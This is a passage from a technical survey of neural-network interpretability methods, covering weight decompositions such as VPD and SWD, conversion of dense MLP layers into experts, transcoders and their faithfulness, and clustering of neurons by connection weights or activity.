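| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded parts fully off | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition is much less robust to an adversary. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent on the strengths of supposedly unneeded parts, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some of this divergence may come from the adversary exploiting noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

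VPD can isolate a function that several attention heads share, which a mask on heads cannot do. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. This was the only query part whose ablation caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs. When both were trained on the model's final output, the best transcoders raised the cross-entropy less than VPD did under their training conditions. Under other conditions, such as receiving the original model's activations instead of the output of earlier transcoders, their added loss was 3 to 20 times larger. VPD's added loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions, which suggests that its parts don't rely on correcting one another's errors.

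VPD takes a lot of compute. The run used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. The network that predicts which parts the model needs is a transformer with roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. For a new model, Bushnaq and colleagues expect the penalty on causal importance and the two learning rates (the decomposition's and the adversary's) to need the most tuning. They recommend judging a run mainly by its loss under a fresh adversary and by the number of parts needed per token.

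### Factoring each matrix into two sparse ones

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, needs far less data. It replaces a matrix W with a product AB, in which both A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it is a rank-one part with few connections. SWD minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

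over sample activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. At 50% sparsity, A and B together have half as many nonzero weights as W. The algorithm alternates between the two factors, fitting one while holding the other fixed and zeroing the weights that exceed the limit.

Unlike VPD, SWD doesn't require the model to use few parts on each input, and its parts add up to W only approximately. When Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small at 75% sparsity, the error in the weights was 42% of W's overall size, but cross-entropy rose by only about 0.008. SWD uses its limited connections for directions that the model's activations often take. A version that used no text reduced the weight error to 37% but predicted less well.

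For the same GPT-2 matrix at 50% sparsity, SWD used 16,384 tokens and raised cross-entropy by 0.0009, while transcoders used about 2 million tokens to get a similar result. For one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, SWD used 2,048 tokens and transcoders used 67 to 134 million.

SWD also gave circuits with fewer edges in these single-matrix tests. On a task about choosing a later year, with zero ablation, SWD at 75% sparsity needed 12,303 edges to keep the full score, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. A factor of about five in this gap comes from the representation alone, because an average SWD unit at that sparsity has 768 edges and each transcoder feature has 3,840. Results were more mixed when the methods replaced a whole MLP, and transcoders were competitive in several comparisons.

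Yan and colleagues' comparison with VPD is weak evidence about VPD itself. The original VPD never matched SWD's fidelity on a single matrix, so they ran the circuit tests on a variant trained to reproduce the layer's output from the selected parts. Bushnaq and colleagues leave that kind of target out of VPD's training because a decomposition can meet it almost perfectly without capturing more of the model's computation.

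Two controls test whether any factorisation would work as well as SWD. One uses singular value decomposition and the other a random orthogonal matrix, and both reproduce W exactly with dense factors. Their circuits needed more edges than SWD's, as expected, because each of their units has 3,840 edges. SWD's circuits also usually needed fewer units, but both controls were competitive on IOI and on part of the docstring task. A small set of units that performs a task is therefore not good evidence that the units are natural parts of the model, since even a random basis can sometimes provide one. A factorisation with the same number of zeros as SWD's, but in random places, would be a closer control for the edge counts.

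Errors accumulate when SWD replaces every attention and MLP matrix. In GPT-2 small, the cross-entropy was then 3.90, which fine-tuning reduced to 3.44. The fine-tuned model's circuits worked on all four tasks, while those from the model trained sparsely from scratch failed the necessity test on IOI and docstring completion. But the fine-tuning trained the model to predict the correct next tokens instead of the original model's predictions, so its computation could have moved away from the original's.

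### Evidence for one sum over another

When every part is on, the sum equals the original weights, so it can't contain a mechanism that the original model lacks. With some parts off, it can, just as a pruned circuit can. VPD also chooses a different set of parts for each token, and the network that makes this choice reads the text on both sides of the token, including the word that the model is about to predict, so its choices could in principle carry information that the original model doesn't have. Varying the strengths of the unneeded parts limits this, because the output has to stay the same when those parts are turned back on.

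The best evidence that VPD's parts are real comes from changing them inside the original model. Removing a single part from the full model changed its top prediction after "The princess lost" from "her" to "his". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. The edit affected the model's predictions on unrelated text less than a LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples did, but more than an adapter trained on 947 examples.

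The number of parts VPD uses also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above) when its capacity was varied from half to four times the main run's, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity. The parts recur across prompts as well. Of the 150 in the circuit for "her" after "The princess lost", 95 appear at the same positions in the circuit for "his" after "The prince lost".

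Different random seeds give substantially different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 at the start of training and 1 for identical parts. Some disagreement is harmless. For example, the identity matrix can be split into two parts in many ways, and only their sum matters. If this were the main cause, grouping parts that the model uses together should restore most of the agreement, but the similarity of the grouped parts was only 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this result is inconclusive. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

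Yan and colleagues likewise say that SWD's units are not unique and can depend on the starting point, the sample text and the sparsity limit. For either method, a claim about a particular part is safer if a similar part appears in several runs and removing it from the original network has the predicted effect.

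## Replacing a dense layer with experts or a wider sparse layer

Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into pieces that need not correspond to individual neurons. A simpler approach converts one MLP layer at a time and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. One method sorts the layer's existing neurons into groups, called experts, and runs only a few experts on each token. Another trains a new, sparser layer to imitate the original and then replaces the original with it. Unlike sorting, this can introduce computations that the original layer never performed.

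### Sorting neurons into experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the experts for each token and only the highest-scoring ones run. Developers usually train such models from scratch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, converted dense ones instead. They worked mainly with T5 language models that they had fine-tuned on particular tasks. In the 700-million-parameter version, T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The conversion has three steps:

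1. Divide the layer's neurons into groups of equal size. One version groups neurons with similar input weights. The other measures how strongly each pair of neurons is active together on the training data, then looks for groups with strong links inside them.
2. Train a router to predict, from the layer's input, the total positive activation in each group. This takes several minutes per layer on one GPU.
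3. For each token, run the groups with the highest predictions and skip the rest.

An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so dividing the neurons into groups leaves the output unchanged as long as every group is on. Turning some groups off removes only those neurons' terms, which changes nothing if the terms were all zero. This holds for any division of the neurons, so an exact match with the original layer is not evidence that the groups are natural ones. *MLPMoE* (2025), for example, splits a layer into branches without training or sample data and adds up their outputs.

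Across the T5 models, 10–30% of the MLP weights were enough to keep over 95% of the original performance. Larger models needed a smaller share. Here is the accuracy of T5-Large with 20% of its neurons running, on judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and reading comprehension:

| Groups | How the router chooses | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
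| Dense original | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | True activations | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained prediction | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar weights | Trained prediction | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Active together | True activations | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Active together | Trained prediction | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

A router that uses the true activations can save at most half of the layer's arithmetic, because every neuron has to process its input before the router can choose. However, it shows how much accuracy the grouping itself loses. Random groups lose at most 2.2 points with this router, so most of the retained accuracy comes from the layer's sparse activations, which were there before the conversion. Better groups mainly make it easier for the trained router to choose the right ones.

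### The cost of running 8 groups out of 64

If a model's residual stream has 1,024 channels, each neuron in a layer needs 1,024 multiplications to read its input and another 1,024 to write its output. A layer with 4,096 neurons therefore needs about 8.39 million multiplications per token. If the neurons are split into 64 groups of 64 and 8 groups are active, 512 neurons run, which takes 1.05 million. A router with 64 hidden units adds 64 × 1,024 + 64 × 64, or about 70,000. The total is 1.12 million, 13.3% of what the full layer needs.

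The whole model speeds up much less than its MLP layers, because attention takes as much computation as before. Running 12.5% of the MLP neurons in T5-Large cut the model's total arithmetic by a factor of 2.4. The model ran 2.28 times faster on a CPU but only 1.47 times faster on a GPU, where some of the routing work is hard to do in parallel. All 4,096 neurons must also stay in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

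### Whether the experts match functions

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, checked whether such groups have recognisable jobs. They divided each MLP they studied in T5 into 16 experts and compiled 576 yes/no tests. Most involved telling apart two senses of a word, while others covered types of fact and tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer. They then counted the experts that held more of these neurons than chance would explain:

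| Share of experts with a concentration | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, groups from MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Random groups of neurons score highly on word senses because the same neurons do well on many of those tests, so an expert that happens to contain a few of them looks specialised. The evidence for real grouping is much stronger for facts and tasks.

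In another test, Zhang and colleagues divided each MLP into 96 experts and added noise to 10% of the experts in the last four layers, choosing those that best predicted the answers to four tasks. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about chance. When the share of neurons receiving noise exceeded 6%, adding noise to the same number of individually chosen neurons did less damage. But accuracy also fell on five tasks that weren't used to choose the experts, and the comparison didn't include randomly chosen experts. The result therefore shows that these neurons matter together, but is weaker evidence that different experts do different jobs.

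The grouping also appears early in training. When the researchers trained T5 from scratch, the experts' rankings on the tests had largely settled after about 15% of training, compared with about 75% for individual neurons. Random groups of neurons settled more slowly than the experts, so averaging over many neurons doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Experts in gated layers

Most current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron computes two numbers from the input, applies a smooth function called Swish to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other. Swish is almost never exactly zero, so skipping a group of neurons nearly always changes the output.

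Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, sort these neurons by their gate activations. They record each neuron's average gate activation on each of 42 language tasks, using five examples per task, and divide the standard deviation across tasks by the mean. In the toy network from the start, neuron s is 3 on both inputs, so its ratio is 0, while d is 1 on one input and 0 on the other, so its ratio is 1. They put the neurons with the strongest average activations into shared experts, which always run, and cluster the rest into experts that the router can skip. Layers with many high-ratio neurons get fewer shared experts. The router needs no training, because it scores each expert with the average of its neurons' gate weights.

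The losses are larger than in T5. At 25% sparsity, LLaMA3-8B's average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 60.4, though an earlier conversion method, CMoE, scored only 57.2. Zhao and colleagues also tried choosing neurons individually for each token by their actual gate values. With half of the neurons off, that version scored 68.2. So the model can do without many neurons on any one token, and much of the loss comes from skipping them in fixed groups based on a router's predictions.

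At higher sparsity, the converted model serves as a starting point for further training. Zhao and colleagues split the MLPs of Qwen2.5-7B into 64 experts, ran 16 of them per token, and trained the model on another 200 billion tokens, enough that the experts were no longer just the original neurons regrouped. The resulting model averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the dense original and 68.3 for the smaller dense Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training.

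### Why sparse experts can imitate a dense layer

Experts can be trained from scratch instead of built from the original neurons. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts to imitate the middle MLP in each of three small language models. These mixtures matched the MLP's output better than an ordinary small MLP with the same number of active neurons. The advantage disappeared when Boix-Adsera repeated the training on random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

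Whether a few active experts can imitate a dense layer depends on the layer's usual inputs as well as the layer itself. If a layer just copies 1,000 numbers and only one is ever nonzero at a time, 1,000 one-neuron experts can do the copying with a single expert active. But if all 1,000 numbers vary independently, a few active neurons can't carry the information. Experts fitted to one kind of text may therefore imitate the layer badly on another.

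### Transcoders

A transcoder is the most common imitation layer in interpretability research. It is an MLP that is usually much wider than the original, with few neurons active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compute its hidden activations and output as

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec,

and train it to minimise

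‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σᵢ|zᵢ|.

A larger λ leaves fewer hidden neurons, or features, active but makes the copy less accurate. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so an analyst can find which features are connected without choosing a prompt.

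Dunefsky and colleagues tested fidelity by swapping a transcoder into the model and measuring the rise in cross-entropy. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. In a blind comparison, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. In Korznikov and colleagues' testbed, where the true neurons are known, the imitating student's output vectors were 53% more similar to those of the true neurons than a sparse autoencoder's were.

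A transcoder can also contain features that hurt performance. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a later year. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the features in one layer's transcoder whose activations varied most across such prompts. With fewer than 24 of these features, the model did better than with the same number of original neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores of all years about equally.

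### What an imitation can invent

Suppose a layer copies two numbers using the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and its training inputs are always (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). A student could instead use ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), plus a third neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), that writes to both outputs:

| Input | Original's output | Neurons active | Student's output | Neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
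| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 |

The student makes no errors on the training inputs and is sparser than the original, so training would select it. But its third neuron detects "both at once", which the original never computes, and the student fails on the unfamiliar input in the last row.

Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, built a toy case involving absolute values and repeated data in which transcoders use a different mechanism from the original model's. They add that this difference is limited because each transcoder has to match the model's state after a single step, so a stack of them can't easily replace one long calculation with another.

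Cross-layer transcoders are more flexible because their features can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy logic model in which they replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that behaves the same way.

### Students that copy the original neurons

A sparse layer trained to imitate a dense one can also reproduce the neurons it was supposed to replace. *Sparse MLP Distillation*, an informal research report, describes a student four times as wide as the original MLP in a small language model trained on children's stories. In 29% of the student's neurons, the output vector closely matched that of an original neuron, which is about one copy per original. The report calls these neurons "neuron simulators". Their input weights matched far less closely, with an average cosine similarity of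 0.15, but the activations of the one simulator plotted in detail had a correlation of 0.99 with those of its original.

The student relied mostly on the simulators, which were as hard to interpret as the original neurons. Their interpretability averaged 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.8 for the student's other features and 3.2 for a sparse autoencoder's features. A reader who had trained similar students replied that a stronger sparsity penalty almost eliminated the simulators. With that penalty, replacing any one of the model's four MLPs with a student preserved 81–96% of that MLP's contribution to the loss.

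Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same thing in 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the same neuron. In late layers, such features typically made up around half of all feature activations. Their evidence suggests that these copies are the most faithful part of a transcoder:

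- They compared the transcoder's slopes, meaning how much each output changes with each input, with those of the original MLP. In one model, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, while the other features gave about 0.05.
- In a transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second run with a different random seed. Nearly half of those were neuron features.
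- In one type of transcoder, the other features often stayed close to their random starting directions. When training started from the neurons' own directions, 92% of features ended up resembling a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start.

The dense layer's original neurons can also serve as the sparse layer. One method keeps only the most active neurons on each token and corrects their combined output with one trained matrix. It gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

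Some of the other features may still be real. Transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases, while neurons almost never did, and one transcoder combined two to four neurons with mixed meanings into a clean feature for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. Their comparison of slopes covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't show what happens under ablation.

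### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, blame transcoders' poor fidelity on the size of their parts. With K features active, the output can only be a combination of K fixed vectors. Their replacement, the Mixture of Decoders, activates K experts instead, each of which is a whole matrix. For GPT-2, 21,490 separate matrices of 3,072 by 768 would need about 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building every expert from one shared matrix D:

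Wₙ = D·diag(cₙ),

where cₙ is a list of 768 scaling factors that belongs to expert n. If none of the factors is zero, Wₙ has the same rank as D. The whole replacement layer then needs only 37.7 million weights, as many as the transcoder they compared it with. Its output is

(Σₙ aₙcₙ) ∗ (Dᵀz),

where aₙ is the strength of expert n (zero for all but K of them), z is a dense hidden layer as wide as the original's or nearly so, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If Dᵀz is (2, 5) and the only active expert has strength 1 and factors (1, 0.5), the output is (2, 2.5).

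In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, replacing a dense layer with this layer raised the cross-entropy less than replacing it with a transcoder of equal size, at every level of sparsity tested. This layer also did better than transcoders with an added direct connection from input to output. Its experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting topics, such as news categories, and at steering generated text towards a theme.

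However, the comparison favours the new layer, because K experts do more than K features. All of the hidden units in z still run on every token, and nothing makes them sparse or readable. An expert's label explains when the layer rescales its output and by how much, but that output comes from an MLP about as dense as the one it replaced. That MLP is also newly trained, so its hidden units may not match the original neurons. Oldfield and colleagues treat the low cross-entropy as some evidence that the experts reproduce the original computation. Comparing the new layer's slopes with the original layer's, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for transcoders, would test this more directly.

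## Clustering neurons by their connections

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats the entire network as a graph and looks for groups of neurons with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. These groups can span several layers and differ in size, whereas MoEfication divides neurons within a single layer into groups of equal size. The groups may not be meaningful, though, because a clustering algorithm returns groups for any network, including a random one.

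### From weights to clusters

The method first appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). For an MLP it has five steps:

1. Make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Leave out any neuron that pruning has disconnected completely.
2. Join neurons in adjacent layers with an edge. Its weight, Aᵢⱼ, is the absolute value of the network's weight between neurons i and j. Biases play no part.
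3. Add up each neuron's edges to get its degree, dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, compute the normalised Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A).
4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and those with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected neurons. The k numbers for a neuron serve as its coordinates.
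5. Sort the neurons into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

The score for the resulting clusters X₁ to Xₖ is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees of its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. The 2020 formula differs from the standard one by a factor of 2, so scores from different papers may need converting. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for large networks, and steps 3 to 5 solve an easier version of the problem approximately.

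Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged in two columns: x₁, h₁, y₁ and x₂, h₂, y₂. Weights within a column are 1, and weights across columns are 0.1. Each hidden neuron has a degree of 2.2 and every other neuron has a degree of 1.1, so each column has a volume of 4.4. The four edges that cross between columns add up to 0.4. Splitting the network by column therefore gives

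n-cut = 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.18,

and about 9% of each column's connection weight leaves it. The eigenvectors lead straight to this split. The first gives every neuron the same number, and the second gives +1 to one column and −1 to the other.

### Why a low score needs a baseline

An n-cut of 0.18 looks low, since the best possible score would be 1 if all eight weights were equal. But the first layer's weights are just two 1s and two 0.1s, which can go into the matrix in six ways. With the second layer unchanged, the best cuts are:

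| First layer | Arrangements | Lowest n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Each input has a strong weight to a different hidden neuron | 2, including the original | 0.18 |
| Both inputs have strong weights to the same hidden neuron | 2 | 0.23 |
| One input has strong weights to both hidden neurons | 2 | 0.62 |

A random shuffle of the weights has a one in three chance of matching the original's score and another one in three chance of coming close. The score of 0.18 looks good mostly because of the mixture of large and small weights, and their arrangement adds little.

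Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the entries of each weight matrix in the trained network, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this many times. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of the shuffled networks.

The 2020 study trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruned them to 90% sparsity. It then divided each network into four clusters and compared the network's score with those of 320 shuffled versions. All 10 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) scored below every one of their shuffled versions, as did 7 of the 10 trained on MNIST (handwritten digits). Of the 10 trained on CIFAR-10, only 1 scored below all of its shuffled versions, and 5 scored above all of theirs.

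Even the positive results are small in absolute terms. The digit networks had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled versions, so about 50% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 51% in the shuffled networks. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic".

### The effects of pruning and dropout

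In 2021 Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 clusters and 50 shuffles per network. They also varied pruning and dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. These are the averages for handwritten digits:

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Weight leaving a cluster | Same, for shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
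| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% | 86% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |

Every network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. Pruning lowers a network's n-cut a lot, but it lowers the shuffles' n-cut almost as much, because a graph with many missing edges is easier to divide no matter which edges are missing. Dropout affects the gap between a network and its shuffles more than pruning does, especially when the two are combined.

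To separate the pattern of zeros from the values of the remaining weights, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights. The trained networks they plotted still scored lower, so the values mattered. But these shuffles scored lower than full shuffles, which means that the pattern of zeros mattered too. (In the vision transformer from *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the zeros accounted for most of the modularity that pruning added.)

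Weight penalties can make n-cut scores misleading. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues discarded these networks and trained new ones. With an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, pruned digit networks scored 10.06, while shuffled versions of them scored 2.72. Small disconnected groups in the shuffled networks may also explain this gap. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without checking the sizes of the clusters.

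### Whether clusters come from learning

Filan and colleagues tested whether repeated weight updates could produce clusters even if the network learns nothing, using images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, too many for the network to memorise, the n-cut before pruning stayed at its untrained level, and after pruning it was no lower than that of the shuffles. With only 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and each had a lower n-cut than every shuffle.

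So the clusters depend on learning, but not on the task having natural parts. The networks that memorised random labels had an average n-cut of 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 of comparable networks trained on real digits.

Other experiments used tasks designed to have parts. In one, each image showed two digits side by side and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the two halves separately before combining them. After pruning, these networks scored 8.46 and their shuffles 9.18, a gap of 0.72. When both halves always showed the same digit and the answer was that digit, the scores were 8.92 and 9.04, a gap of 0.12. This suggests that parallel work encourages clusters, but on Fashion-MNIST the corresponding gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. If separate kinds of input led to separate clusters, mixing two unrelated datasets should also have produced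 lower scores than either dataset alone, but it did not.

### Larger image networks

In a convolutional network, each channel applies one small filter across the whole image, so Filan and colleagues make channels the nodes. The edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice connecting them. A three-by-three slice with nine weights of 0.1 gives an edge weight of 0.9. If batch normalisation rescales a channel, the edge weight has to include that scaling. Filan and colleagues leave the input and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

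Small convolutional networks gave mostly negative results. After pruning, none of the 40 trained on digits and clothing scored below all their shuffles. A larger network, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, scored below all its shuffles in each of five runs with dropout and pruning, averaging 6.34 against the shuffles' 7.98. With pruning alone, it scored 8.13, far above its shuffles' 3.60.

Six publicly available ImageNet classifiers all scored below at least 99 of 100 shuffles:

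| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 |

Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut by far, but its designers built it from parallel branches, and shuffling the weights within that design hardly changes the score. Its clusters mostly recover the architecture already specified in the code.

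Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found the clusters in pretrained models "highly enmeshed", so they trained models with an added loss that discourages interaction between clusters. Those models had smaller circuits, but their structure came from the new training, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models.

### Choices that change the clusters

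The number of clusters, k, has no correct value. When Filan and colleagues clustered pruned MLPs, nearly all the networks scored below their shuffled versions with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none of the 40 did with two, so it makes sense to report results for several values of k. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) runs k-means from five random starts for each k from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the best modularity score.

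That study also keeps the sign and direction of each weight. With absolute values, a neuron that suppresses another counts as closely tied to it, just like one that excites it. The alternative score rewards positive connections inside a cluster and penalises negative ones. Either convention can be reasonable, since suppressing a wrong answer may be part of the same job as promoting the right one.

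The scale of the weights is a more serious problem. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes the graph. If we do this to h₁ in the small example, the n-cut for the two columns rises from 0.18 to 0.29. The best division now groups y₁ with the other column and has an n-cut of 0.28.

Shuffling doesn't remove this problem, because the shuffled networks start from the same rescaled weights. Fixing the scale before clustering works better. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) scales each neuron's vector of input weights to length 1. Filan and colleagues used a similar rule when they trained networks to be clusterable, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut by rescaling neurons without separating any clusters.

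An analyst can cluster the whole network at once or one layer at a time. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did both in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. In the layer-by-layer version, they clustered each layer using only its connections to adjacent layers. In the whole-network version, they divided any cluster that spanned several layers into one part per layer, because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things.

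### Graphs for transformers

Neurons in different layers of a transformer have no weights between them, since they communicate through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead measures how well the directions one component writes to match those another reads from:

C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖·‖W‖),

where W is the writer's output matrix, R is the reader's input matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine similarity between the first one's output weights and the second one's input weights. Dividing by the sizes of both matrices means that rescaling a neuron has no effect.

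If the directions were random, C² would average exactly 1/d in a residual stream with d channels, or about 0.0013 in GPT-2 small. Only about 14 pairs of neurons in that model should reach a C of 0.2 by chance, but 140,927 do.

To cluster GPT-2's 144 attention heads, Wang kept only connections that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they crossed. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard community-detection algorithm then found five groups of heads, which were stable across ten random seeds. Each group spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the algorithm wasn't just grouping heads by layer. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads from the same layers.

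Weights show only which components can affect each other. Two connected components may rarely be active on the same input, which is a reason to look at activity as well.

### Clustering by activity

Hod and colleagues built a second kind of graph by running a validation set through the network and joining neurons whose activations are correlated. Each edge's weight is the square of the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the two neurons' activations. They measured the activations before ReLU, because the size of a negative value may carry information that ReLU deletes. Unlike the weight graph, this one can link neurons in the same layer or in distant layers.

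Correlation is one of several ways to define similarity between neurons. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared four measures. Two are upstream, based on how inputs affect the neurons, and two are downstream, based on how the neurons affect the output. In the formulas, hᵢ is a neuron's activation, x the input, y the output and L the loss. Each measure takes the absolute value of the result.

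| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance (upstream) | their activations vary together across inputs | cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) |
| Input sensitivity (upstream) | the same small changes to an input affect both | average of (∂hᵢ/∂x)·(∂hⱼ/∂x) |
| Output sensitivity (downstream) | changing either one moves the outputs in the same direction or in opposite directions | average of (∂y/∂hᵢ)·(∂y/∂hⱼ) |
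| Loss curvature (downstream) | the effect of one on the loss depends on the other | average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

Each measure also has a normalised version, which stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating. To find clusters, Lange and colleagues maximise the modularity score

Q = Σ over clusters of [share of all similarity that lies inside the cluster − (share of all similarity that involves its neurons)²].

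The second term is what a random arrangement would give, so putting every neuron in one cluster scores zero. Maximising Q also chooses the number of clusters. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) explains that minimising the n-cut is equivalent to maximising a version of Q that divides each cluster's term by the total degree of its neurons.

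A network with four hidden neurons shows why upstream and downstream measures can disagree. Its inputs x and y are positive and vary independently, and all its weights are 1:

| Neuron | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| a | x | output 1 |
| b | x | output 2 |
| c | y | output 1 |
| d | y | output 2 |

Covariance groups a with b and c with d, because each pair has identical activations. Output sensitivity groups a with c and b with d, because each pair affects the same output. Neither grouping is wrong, and clustering the weight graph doesn't determine which one to use. The graph's eight nodes form a ring, so four different cuts tie for the best n-cut, 0.5. Two of them group the hidden neurons by input and the other two by output.

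Lange and colleagues found the same disagreement in 249 small trained digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The two upstream measures usually gave similar clusters, and so did the two downstream ones, but upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. Training narrowed the difference only slightly. They acknowledge that digit recognition may not have a modular solution, so the two kinds of cluster might be more alike on a task with clearer parts. Upstream clusters are better suited to studying what information the network keeps together, and downstream clusters to removing or replacing a part.

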